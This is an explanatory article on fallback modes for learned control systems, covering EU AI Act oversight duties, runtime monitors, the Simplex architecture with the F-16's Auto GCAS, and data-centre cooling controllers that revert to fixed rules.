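# Fallback modes for AI systems: switching to fixed rules or asking a human when a learned system may fail

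## What a fallback mode is and what it must decide

A fallback mode is the behaviour an AI system switches to when its normal, learned behaviour no longer looks reliable. The system may switch to a simpler program, stop, or wait for a person. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), drawn up by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, describe two of these options. AI systems may "switch from a statistical to rule-based procedure" or "ask for a human operator before continuing their action".

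The "statistical procedure" is a learned controller, a component that makes decisions using a model trained on data, such as a neural network that finds a runway in a camera image. A rule-based controller follows explicit rules that people have written. It often performs worse in ordinary conditions, but engineers can read the rules and predict what it will do. A system can involve a person in several ways. It can make a confirmation request, which means asking someone a question and waiting for the answer before it acts. It can use deferral, passing one decision to a person while it continues to handle the others. It can also hand over continuous control in a takeover, as when a driver has to take the wheel of a moving car.

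The guidelines are voluntary, and their sentence leaves open when to switch, how fast, and whether the rules or the person would do better than the model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts some of this into binding law by requiring systems that it classes as high-risk to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The European Commission's text of *Article 15* adds that robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", which may include backup or fail-safe plans. These plans are optional, so a provider who achieves robustness in some other way does not have to have a fallback mode. *Recital 75*, an explanatory passage of the Act reprinted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when there are certain anomalies or when it operates outside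 "predetermined boundaries".

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* makes human oversight compulsory for high-risk systems. Providers must build these systems so that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and interrupt them with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. This presupposes that a safe state exists and that the system can reach it. The article also requires confirmation before action in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with a possible exemption for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

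None of these duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, they will apply from 2 August 2028. A system on the market before its date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Most of the Act does not apply directly to civil aviation or, since the amendment, to machinery. Lawmakers are to write corresponding requirements into the rules for those sectors.

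### Trigger, action, time and return

Engineers designing a fallback must decide what triggers it, what the system then does, how much time there is to do it, and how normal operation resumes.

A runtime monitor, which checks the system during operation, usually triggers the fallback. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. Some check whether the system is still inside its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, such as places, weather and times of day. Others look for out-of-distribution input, which differs from the training data in ways that may make the model's output unreliable. For example, a runway in fog may be outside the domain, while one with odd markings may be inside it but unlike anything in the training data. A third group checks the model's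 internal states or outputs for signs that this particular model is about to go wrong. The groups overlap only partly, since a model can handle a strange image and fail on an ordinary one. The section on aircraft taxiing covers how well such detection works in practice.

Once the monitor triggers, something else has to act. In a design pattern for AI products, Microsoft advises teams to set a confidence threshold and to fall back to another automated method or a person when the system reaches it. The automated method can be an older technology or a simpler version of the same model. In control engineering, the component that takes over is called the backup controller. The section on fighter aircraft describes one that engineers had verified beforehand.

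The time available runs from the trigger to the last moment when the action can still prevent harm. A backup controller may need only a fraction of a second, but a person needs time to notice the signal, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. Microsoft's list of pitfalls includes fallbacks that come too late to help, hand-off signals that are unclear or late, and users who do not know how to take over or what to do next. A fallback that works well with a minute to spare can be useless with three seconds, so a description of the action should also state the time available.

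Designers tend to think least about how a system returns to normal operation. If it returns as soon as the monitor's reading drops below the threshold, it may switch back and forth between two controllers when conditions stay near the limit. Common remedies are to set a stricter threshold for returning to normal operation than for leaving it, or to require a person to release the system. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2021) cites two automotive reference works which both state that a system in a safe state must stay there until some additional measure, such as an external reset, releases it.

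### Systems that can stop and systems that cannot

Whether stopping is acceptable depends on what the system controls. A fail-safe system is one that can stop safely, such as a factory robot that freezes or a railway signal that turns red. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a failure, at least at a minimum level, because it cannot safely stop right away. The flight controls of an airliner at cruising altitude are the usual example.

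Engineers use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. Stolte and colleagues reviewed the literature and found many papers on automated vehicles that didn't define the terms, and others that contradicted one another. One work uses "fail-safe" to mean designed not to fail. They also cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who places the safe state in the controlled object and not in the computer, so shutting a program down cleanly is not enough if the vehicle is still rolling. Another of their sources, the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls a component fail-safe only for a stated kind of failure and a stated situation. By that standard, "the car is fail-safe because it stops" is incomplete, because stopping after a sensor fault may be safe in a quiet street but not on a level crossing.

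For road vehicles, the stop is called a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. In SAE J3016, the standard that grades driving automation from 0 to 5, this condition helps separate Level 3 from Level 4. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, but a person in the vehicle must be ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4, the system drives within its domain and must reach a minimal risk condition without a person's help. Stolte and colleagues note that from Level 4 upwards, engineers can no longer include the driver as a fallback layer in the safety argument and have to find a replacement.

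### When falling back is worth it

A simple rule says when a system should fall back. Let p be the probability that the system fails if it carries on, and r the probability that things go wrong under the fallback. Let L be the cost of a failure and k the cost of the interruption itself, which arises whether or not anything was really amiss. Carrying on has an expected cost of pL. Falling back has an expected cost of rL + k. Falling back is the cheaper choice when pL is greater than rL + k, and dividing by L gives:

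**p > r + k/L**

The rule assumes that a failure is equally bad with or without the fallback. If a failure under the fallback is milder, such as a bump at walking pace instead of a crash at speed, that failure needs its own, smaller L. All four parts of the design affect the rule. The monitor estimates p, the action and the time available largely determine r, and a slow return to normal operation raises k.

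People often treat r and k as zero. If both were, any p above zero would justify falling back, and the learned controller would never run. The error is easiest to see when the fallback is a human. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a speaker's complaint that too many people see oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is looking, which amounts to setting r to zero. Article 14 of the AI Act allows for human error by requiring that overseers be made aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

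The size of r can matter far more than the size of k. Suppose that a failure costs €1,000,000 and an interruption €1,000, so that k/L is 0.001. With a perfect fallback, the system should switch as soon as p exceeds 0.1%. If the fallback goes wrong once in fifty uses, the threshold rises to 2.1%. A larger L barely lowers this threshold, because k/L shrinks towards zero but r stays the same. When lives are at stake, it is therefore reasonable to disregard the cost of the interruption, but this does not justify stopping whenever there is doubt if the stop is itself dangerous.

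Sometimes k includes danger as well as lost time or money. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022) examines a drone that has to choose a place to land, and counts each safe site that the monitor rejects as a false positive. If there are too many false positives, the drone takes so long to choose that the delay becomes a hazard.

*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) defines measures for the same considerations. A monitor's safety gain is the hazard it removes, its residual hazard is the hazard that remains, and its availability cost is the useful performance it takes away. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system without the monitor. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes one way to obtain such figures, which is to run the same simulated scenarios with and without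 the monitor, then count the dangerous errors it prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

### Why most alarms can be false

A monitor can miss a failure or raise a false alarm when the system is working correctly. Because failures are rare in any system fit for use, even a monitor with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 100 out of 100,000 decisions would be failures, a monitor that catches 95% of the failures and wrongly triggers on 2% of the other decisions would raise 95 correct alarms and 1,998 false ones.

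| | Monitor triggers | Monitor stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound decisions | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,093 triggers, 95 are real failures, or about 1 in 22. Catching every failure would hardly change the proportion, since 100 of 2,098 triggers would then be real failures. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 2% to 0.1% would raise the proportion to almost half.

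*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which tests a monitor for a car's perception system, notes that false alarms trigger unnecessary interventions, which make the perception component less available.

A monitor can be useful even if few of its alarms are real. In the example, a trigger raises p from 0.1% to about 4.5%, and whether that justifies falling back depends on r and k. If the fallback goes wrong in 2% of its uses, falling back on all 2,093 triggers leads to about 42 failures, compared with 95 if the system carries on. The interruptions, at the €1,000 assumed earlier, cost about as much as two more failures, so the monitor is well worth having. If the fallback goes wrong in 5% of its uses, the same policy leads to about 105 failures, ten more than if the system had ignored every alarm. About 100 of them would happen when the learned controller had been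 working correctly.

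## Fighter aircraft: switching to a verified backup controller

Engineers can make a fallback more reliable by choosing a backup controller simple enough to verify. Verifying it means showing, before anyone relies on it, that it meets its safety requirements. The F-16 fighter has carried such a system since 2014.

### Ground collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from the human pilot when an F-16 is about to fly into the ground. Its monitor and backup work the same way regardless of who or what is flying, so engineers can put the same arrangement around a neural network, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues explain in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2022).

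The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), NASA and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin developed the system to prevent crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground. These crashes can happen when a pilot loses consciousness in a hard turn, becomes disoriented or concentrates too long on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

The system predicts a collision using the aircraft's position, motion and known performance, along with a digital map of the terrain. It projects the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and it triggers when that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain. The aircraft always recovers by rolling until its wings are level and then pulling up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.

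In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning at nearly 9 g. Hobbs and colleagues report that his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a cockpit warning and his instructor's radio calls had no effect. Auto GCAS then flew its manoeuvre and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Engineers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance, it needs little computing power, and pilots recognise it from their training, but it is not always the best escape. Less agile aircraft may need more than one option. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft consider three or more manoeuvres, and a common approach is to wait until only one would still work, then fly it.

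The F-16 system also waits until the last moment, because fighter pilots often dive or fly low on purpose. Its developers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". According to Hobbs and colleagues, this order was critical to pilots' acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

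The developers used an experiment to decide how late the system should activate. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The researchers measured how much longer the pilots could have waited before a recovery would just scrape the ground. They settled on a threshold of 1.5 seconds. If the system activates with less time than that left, an attentive pilot would already have pulled up, so the activation is not a nuisance.

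The system holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft's course clears the terrain, then returns control to the pilot, even if the pilot is still unconscious. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science that in two incidents over Nevada in 2020, the pilots woke during the pull-up and helped to complete the recovery. Pilots can also interrupt the system, switch it off or select smaller buffers for low flying.

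AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin reports 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither source dates its count. Both count only successes, so they don't show how often the system failed to prevent a collision or pulled up unnecessarily. AFRL says the system can prevent 98% of ground collisions.

Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will begin fitting Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers. Older aircraft can be difficult to convert. According to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*, Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, so they need new wiring, structural work and a special flight control computer, and may have to wait until 2028. It is unclear whether Auto GCAS would have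 saved the F-16V that disappeared. Its pilot had reported a computer fault and said that he was ejecting, and the system does not activate when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

### The Simplex architecture

Auto GCAS is an example of the Simplex architecture, a general design that the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues introduced. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), they originally designed it to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while the system was running.

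The design has three parts. The advanced controller runs the machine in normal operation, and may be a neural network or any other unverified program that performs well. The backup controller is simpler, and engineers have verified it. The decision module is the runtime monitor, and it chooses which controller's command reaches the machine.

The choice depends on the system's state, meaning quantities such as its position and speed at a given moment. A state is recoverable if the backup controller could take over and keep the system safe from then on. This is stricter than being safe at the moment. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but can no longer stop in time.

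Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define the recoverable states precisely. Let f(s, a) be the state that follows state s after one control cycle with command a, and let β(s) be the backup controller's command in state s. The recoverable region R is the largest set of states that meets two conditions:

- R contains no unsafe state.
- If s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

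Each control cycle then has four steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command a for the current state s.
2. The decision module works out the next state, f(s, a).
3. If the next state is in R, the module passes the command on.
4. If the next state is outside R, the module sends the backup's command β(s) instead.

A system that starts in R never leaves it. The module passes on the proposed command only if the next state is in R, and otherwise uses the backup's command, which leads to a state in R by definition. This holds however the advanced controller works, so engineers can replace or retrain it without repeating the verification. The backup also does not have to do the same job as the advanced controller. For example, the backup for a self-driving car might only brake. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this freedom as fundamental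 to Simplex. In the earlier decision rule, r is the chance that things go wrong under the fallback, and verification aims to bring it close to zero.

The decision module can check whether a state is in R in two ways. If engineers have calculated R in advance, the check is fast, but the calculation is often impractical for complex systems and tends to give a region smaller than the true one. The module can instead simulate the backup's behaviour from the next state onwards, as Auto GCAS does when it projects its recovery path. Simulation works better for complex systems and changing surroundings, but its predictions become less accurate the further ahead they go.

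### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling towards a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The decision module checks the car every 0.5 seconds. Until the next check, the advanced controller could accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s². The backup controller brakes at 5 m/s² until the car stops.

Braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² takes 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m, but the switch must come earlier because the car may first accelerate for a whole cycle. During that cycle it covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 10.25 m and reaches 21 m/s, from which it needs 21²/(2 × 5) = 44.1 m to stop. The switch must therefore come when the car is about 54 m from the obstacle. If a wet road limits braking to 3 m/s², this distance rises to about 84 m.

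| | Dry road (5 m/s²) | Wet road (3 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before the next check | 10.25 m | 10.25 m |
| Speed at the next check | 21 m/s | 21 m/s |
| Braking distance from that speed | 44.1 m | 73.5 m |
| Latest distance for switching | 54.35 m | 83.75 m |

If the engineers assumed a dry road and the road is wet, the car can start braking 44.1 m from the obstacle and hit it at about 13 m/s, or 48 km/h. The decision module and the backup would both have worked as designed. The proof that the car never leaves the recoverable region would still be correct, but its guarantee applies only if the car has the grip the engineers assumed.

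Engineers could assume the worst road at all times, but the backup would then take control 30 m earlier than necessary whenever the road was dry. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) instead constructs safe regions for several candidate controllers during operation, according to the context. For the car, this would mean a longer switching distance in the rain, but the system would then depend on recognising that the road was wet.

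Checking more often, every 0.1 seconds, also cuts the dry-road distance from 54 m to about 43 m, but it requires more computing. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) addresses this trade-off with a set of backup controllers, each for a different interval between control updates, and a policy for switching among them within a resource limit.

### Checking the backup during operation

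Many systems have no backup as easy to verify as braking. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a design in which a decision module checks each plan the backup produces before the system relies on it, so the backup does not have to be verified in advance.

In each cycle, the advanced controller proposes one command, and the backup controller adds a sequence of commands that should keep the system safe afterwards. The decision module simulates the proposed command and the backup sequence together. It accepts them only if the system would stay safe throughout and could then safely repeat the last command forever. A car's sequence, for example, might end with it stopped at the roadside.

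If the decision module accepts the sequence, it stores the sequence and carries out the first command, which comes from the advanced controller. If it rejects the sequence, or the check takes too long, it carries out the next command from the sequence it stored earlier. The system therefore always has a sequence that has passed the check. Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever the two controllers propose, provided that it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module accepts only safe ones. This guarantee would hold even if the module rejected every new sequence, so they also prove that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the backup controller and decision module work optimally.

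The tests used simulated groups of F-16s that started around a circle and flew towards the opposite side. The advanced controller was an ordinary autopilot that steered each aircraft straight across. The backup used neural networks from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks compressed a lookup table of hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers had designed them for encounters between two aircraft, so mistakes were likely with larger groups. The decision module required a separation of 1,500 feet, well above the 500 feet that defines a near mid-air collision.

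| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks without the check | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

The check prevented dangerous encounters in the groups of three and fifteen aircraft. The group of four was safe with or without the check, but the networks alone sent the aircraft on much wider detours. Black-Box Simplex overrode the autopilot only as much as the 1,500-foot limit required.

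These results depend on an accurate model of the aircraft. In the F-16 study, the module checked each plan against a single predicted future, without wind or measurement errors. The researchers included such uncertainty in a separate simulation of seven small robots, where the calculations took about 2 milliseconds. However, they describe the same kind of analysis as currently intractable for large nonlinear systems such as the fifteen aircraft.

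Simulation speed is another limit. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, checking a 30-second plan would take about eight seconds, but the controllers chose new commands every two seconds. A late check does not endanger the aircraft, because the module can follow its stored plan, but the advanced controller spends less time flying the aircraft.

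Some learned controllers come with a neural certificate, a second network whose output is supposed to show that the system will remain safe. Verifying this network over every possible state is difficult, so *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) verifies it while the system is running.

### Returning control and retraining

In the original Simplex design, the backup stayed in control until a person re-enabled the advanced controller. Returning control automatically is more useful, but it can cause chatter, which is repeated switching between the two controllers. In the braking example, a car that brakes harder than the model assumes soon has enough distance for the decision module to accept the advanced controller's commands again. If the advanced controller then accelerates, the backup must brake again. Hobbs and colleagues note that chatter can wear out mechanical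 parts, interrupt equipment and make the ride unpleasant for passengers.

Phan and colleagues' solution, Neural Simplex, has two ways to set a stricter condition for returning control to the learned controller. In the first, the decision module simulates the learned controller for several cycles and returns control only if that controller would not trigger the fallback in that time. In the second, the module waits until the system is far enough from the switching boundary.

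A simulated rover used the distance method while trying to reach a target among obstacles. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, the rover needs 0.2 m to brake. The backup takes over if the next step would bring an obstacle closer than 0.41 m, which is the braking distance plus a safety distance of 0.2 m and an allowance of 0.01 m for gaps between the rover's sensors. The backup hands back control only when every obstacle is at least 0.81 m away.

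Neural Simplex also retrains the learned controller while the backup controls the rover. The network continues to propose commands, but they do not reach the rover. A simulator predicts what each command would have done, and the training algorithm heavily penalizes any that would have taken the rover out of the recoverable region. The rover stays safe during retraining because the decision module still checks every command.

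The researchers ran the rover from 10,000 random starting points. The backup took over in 456 of these runs, which gave the network about 71,000 training updates. They then tested the network on its own from 1,000 starting points:

| Outcome of 1,000 runs | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the target | 865 | 970 |
| Proposed an unrecoverable command | 100 | 8 |
| Ran out of time | 35 | 22 |

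Extending the original training by up to three million samples helped less, presumably because retraining concentrated on situations the rover had met. The obstacles stayed in the same places during training and testing, so the figures do not show how much the network would improve somewhere new. The rover also still needs its backup, since there were eight failures in 1,000 runs.

Another of their experiments shows how a fallback can hide a learned controller's weaknesses. They trained networks to balance a simulated inverted pendulum. When the backup replaced each unrecoverable command and the network learned only from the replacement, the trained network proposed an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs. When the network was instead penalized for its own bad commands, it proposed none. In the first case, the backup had prevented accidents during training but had also kept the network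 from learning which commands to avoid.

### What switching costs

The most common drawback of a backup controller is the performance lost when it takes over earlier than necessary. An accurate model of the system and a backup that can recover from more situations both reduce this loss.

Designers can also avoid an abrupt switch. Hobbs and colleagues describe active set invariance filtering, which replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. If the advanced controller issues command u*, the filter chooses the command u that minimizes ‖u − u*‖² while keeping the system in its safe region. A car with such a filter would start braking gently, well before it needed full braking. Filtering largely eliminates chatter but generally needs more computing power. In a simple simulation of a vehicle approaching an obstacle, the filters were also slightly more cautious than switching.

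A harder problem is that the boundary leaves out some dangers. Phan and colleagues also tested Neural Simplex on a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. Its backup turns the insulin pump off, because the system cannot remove insulin already given. A state counts as recoverable if the patient's blood sugar will not fall too low once the pump is off. Blood sugar that is too high is also harmful, and leaving the pump off makes it worse, but the boundary does not account for it.

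Auto GCAS needs separate rules for dangers of this kind. It must not activate during landing or air-to-air refuelling, even though a pull-up might look correct from altitude and speed alone. Boundaries can also conflict. If an aircraft is about to both hit the ground and enter a no-fly zone, a system that deals with the most urgent threat first may climb into the no-fly zone.

Every such boundary also depends on correct measurements. If the navigation system failed without anyone noticing, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so engineers added checks that disable it when its data are unreliable. Learned perception makes unreliable data harder to detect, because a network can miss an obstacle while every sensor is working. The braking rule would then use the distance to something further away and let the car continue. The section on aircraft taxiing examines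 this kind of failure. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies the architecture to perception, using a learned component and a safety component that cooperate.

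## Data-centre cooling: returning from a learned controller to fixed rules

When a learned controller runs a data centre's cooling, the backup is usually the set of rules that ran it before. The reason to trust those rules is their long record of keeping the same servers cool, rather than the kind of proof engineers produce for an aircraft's backup controller. Returning to them is the closest real example of the switch from a statistical to a rule-based procedure in the European guidelines.

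Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and chillers, pumps, cooling towers and fans carry it away. Cooling accounts for about 30–40% of a large data centre's energy use, according to *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In a conventional plant, a building management system decides which machines run and gives each one a setpoint, a target such as 45°F (7°C) for chilled water. Engineers call the rules for these decisions the sequence of operations. Each machine has its own control loop that holds it to its setpoint, so a learned controller can take over choosing the setpoints without changing the rest of the plant.

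### Google's system of 2018

Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind began in 2016 with a system that only made recommendations, which data-centre managers could follow or ignore. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports savings of around 40% in the cooling systems. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics later objected to the claim's lack of peer review and reproducibility.

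Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling directly in several data centres, according to Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*. Every five minutes, it went through these steps:

1. Thousands of sensors send a snapshot of the cooling system to the cloud.
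2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards actions in which it has low confidence and actions that break the operators' safety constraints.
4. It selects the remaining actions with the lowest predicted energy use and sends them to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks them against its own constraints before carrying them out.

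The local check can catch an instruction that was corrupted in transmission or a mistake in the cloud's list of constraints. But if the local and cloud checks both depend on the same faulty sensor, neither helps.

If the learned controller violates a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to what Gamble and Gao call a "neutral state", which they do not define. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and the site then runs on its own rules.

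Google reported that the energy needed per unit of cooling was about 12% lower than before AI control when direct control began, and about 30% lower nine months later. Because the comparison is with past performance, it may also reflect other changes, such as new equipment or a mild winter. Google gave up some possible savings by keeping the system within a narrower operating range than it could have used.

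### Reverting to the rules in two commercial buildings

DeepMind and Google then tested a similar system with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments on the chiller plants of a university and of a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by rewarding good results, in this case low energy use. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) classifies these experiments as reinforcement learning but requires a public primary source before classifying Google's data-centre system the same way.

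For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other building. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, so the savings over an average plant would probably be larger.

The controller had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on later sensor readings. It could always satisfy the first group by never proposing a forbidden setting. The second group required prediction, because a setting chosen now might make the water too warm ten minutes later. Ten neural networks predicted each reading, and the program kept an action only if

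**μ + ασ ≤ u**

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the spread (standard deviation) of the ten predictions, u is the limit, and α, which sets the degree of caution, was 1. Suppose the limit is 45°F and the average prediction is 44.5°F. With a spread of 0.3°F the action passes, but with a spread of 0.8°F it fails. The networks should disagree more about situations that were rare in their training data, so the controller stays further from the limit there. If all ten make the same mistake, the spread gives no warning.

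The rules ran the plant by default, and the learned controller could take over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules automatically if the learned controller broke a constraint by more than the tolerated amount or found no permissible action. Staff at either company could also switch the learned controller off if its recommendations made them uncomfortable. Trane then had to flip the switch by hand before AI control could resume. This prevents the repeated switching described in the previous section.

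Some of the triggers were false alarms. Facility managers had never needed to write down their constraints so exactly, and some of the constraints conflicted, so the controller sometimes had no permitted action even though nothing was wrong with the plant. Luo and colleagues also found that the fixed rules sometimes took actions forbidden to the learned controller, and that both controllers sometimes broke limits that were too tight. In those cases, the fixed rules would have failed the same check that triggered the switch to them. The engineers worked with Trane to correct the constraints.

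The learned controller also contained rules. To protect the chillers, it could switch them on and off at most once every two hours, but its networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. The engineers therefore wrote rules for how many chillers to run and left most other decisions to the networks.

### Learned cooling in 2025 and 2026

Operators have since put learned controllers into production data centres, although the published evidence is still limited. In *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, Ullah, Begum and Ullah (2026) classified 28 control studies based on their abstracts. Eighteen had tested their methods only in simulation, and five had run them on physical hardware or at a production site.

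In 2024, Zhan and colleagues ran their learned controller for over 2,000 hours in a Chinese production data centre that hosts a large video website. Compared with conventional control loops, it reduced the ratio of the air-cooling units' energy use to the servers' by 14–21% and caused no temperature violations. At first, the operator let it control only four units in each room. The others stayed under conventional control, so the fallback was already running and a bad decision could affect only part of the room.

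A learned model has set the airflow in one group of Meta's data centres since 2021, replacing simpler logic in the building management system. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports that the model cut fan energy by 20% and water use by 4%, and always kept temperatures within specification. Engineers trained it in a simulator because learning on the live plant could have caused overheating. Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026) says the company has since extended the approach to its air-cooled data centres.

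Another approach is to test the learned controller more thoroughly before it acts. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, use a digital twin, a simulation updated with live sensor data. Candidate controllers run in the twin, and experts check them before they control the real plant. This saved up to 4.09% of energy in their case studies, but Zhang and colleagues describe production-scale use as in its early stages. They also cite industry surveys in which the share of respondents who trusted AI decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024, partly because operators worried about new points of failure.

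### The cost of an unnecessary return

A fallback has far more time to take over in cooling than in flying. Auto GCAS acts with about 1.5 seconds to spare, while the cooling controllers at Google and in the Trane experiments made a decision every five minutes. If a learned controller stops responding, the cooling equipment can generally hold its last setpoints while the fixed rules take over.

A false alarm also costs little. In one of the Chinese server rooms, the air-cooling units used energy equal to 4.42% of the servers' consumption under conventional control and 3.40% when the learned controller ran all the units. With the servers drawing 578 kW, the difference is about 5.9 kW, or 141 kWh a day. At an assumed price of $0.15 per kWh, an unnecessary day under conventional control costs about $21. This is a rough estimate because the measurements come from different months.

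This $21 is k in the decision rule from the first section. Zhang and colleagues report that nearly 20% of high-impact outages cost more than $1 million. If L is $1 million, the threshold for falling back, k/L, is about 0.002%. It rises to about 0.1% if the rules fail once in 1,000 uses, so the rules' reliability matters much more than the energy they waste.

### Smooth transfer

The rules may also take over a plant in a state they would never have produced. In the Trane experiments, the learned controller often ran the cooling towers harder to produce colder water, which reduced the chillers' power use. The rules kept the setpoint for that water's temperature fixed. The effects of one controller could carry over to the next, so the researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover from their comparison.

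Smooth transfer, also called bumpless transfer, prevents a sudden jump in the commands when control passes from one controller to another. Gamble and Gao list it among Google's safety mechanisms. *AI Controls Support AI Demand Surge* (2024), a promotional article by the supplier Phaidra written as a fictional operator's diary, describes a plant that returns smoothly to its fixed rules if the connection fails or an operator makes a manual change outside the AI's constraints.

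A common method works on the control loop's memory. Suppose that a loop sets a fan's speed as

**u = Ke + I**

where e is the number of degrees by which the room is too warm, K is the loop's gain, and I is a term that builds up while the error persists. The learned controller has been running the fan at 60%. The room is 1°C too warm, K is 5 percentage points per degree, and I still has a value of 80 from the last time the rules were in control. If the rules simply took over, the fan would jump to 5 × 1 + 80 = 85%. For a smooth transfer, the software first sets I to 60 − 5 × 1 = 55. The fan then stays at 60% at the moment of the handover, and I gradually raises its speed for as long as the room remains too warm.

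A gradual change can be less safe than an immediate one if overheating triggered the fallback, because the fans may need to speed up at once. Zhan and colleagues, for example, smooth their controller's commands by averaging the latest one with the previous four. At one command every five minutes, a sudden change takes 20 minutes to reach its full effect.

Smooth transfer also helps little with equipment that is either on or off. If the learned controller has just switched off a chiller and the two-hour limit also applies to the fixed rules, the chiller may have to stay off for most of two hours after the rules take over.

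### Keeping the old rules fit for use

Fixed rules stay predictable, but the cooling plant they control changes. Luo and colleagues describe chillers that lose capacity over months or years as dirt and scale build up, and temperature sensors that drift. They retrained their learned controller every day on the latest data. Fixed rules stay the same until somebody revises them, and people have less reason to revise rules that rarely run.

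A learned controller can hide the need for maintenance by compensating for an inaccurate sensor. At one site, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the main sensor for the water supply. The learned controller worked out that it could set the chiller to 47°F and still meet the supply limit of 45°F. If the rules had taken over with a setpoint of 45°F, they would have produced water at 43°F, which is safe but wasteful. If the chiller's sensor had instead read 2°F too low, the learned controller would still have met the limit, but the rules would have produced water at 47°F.

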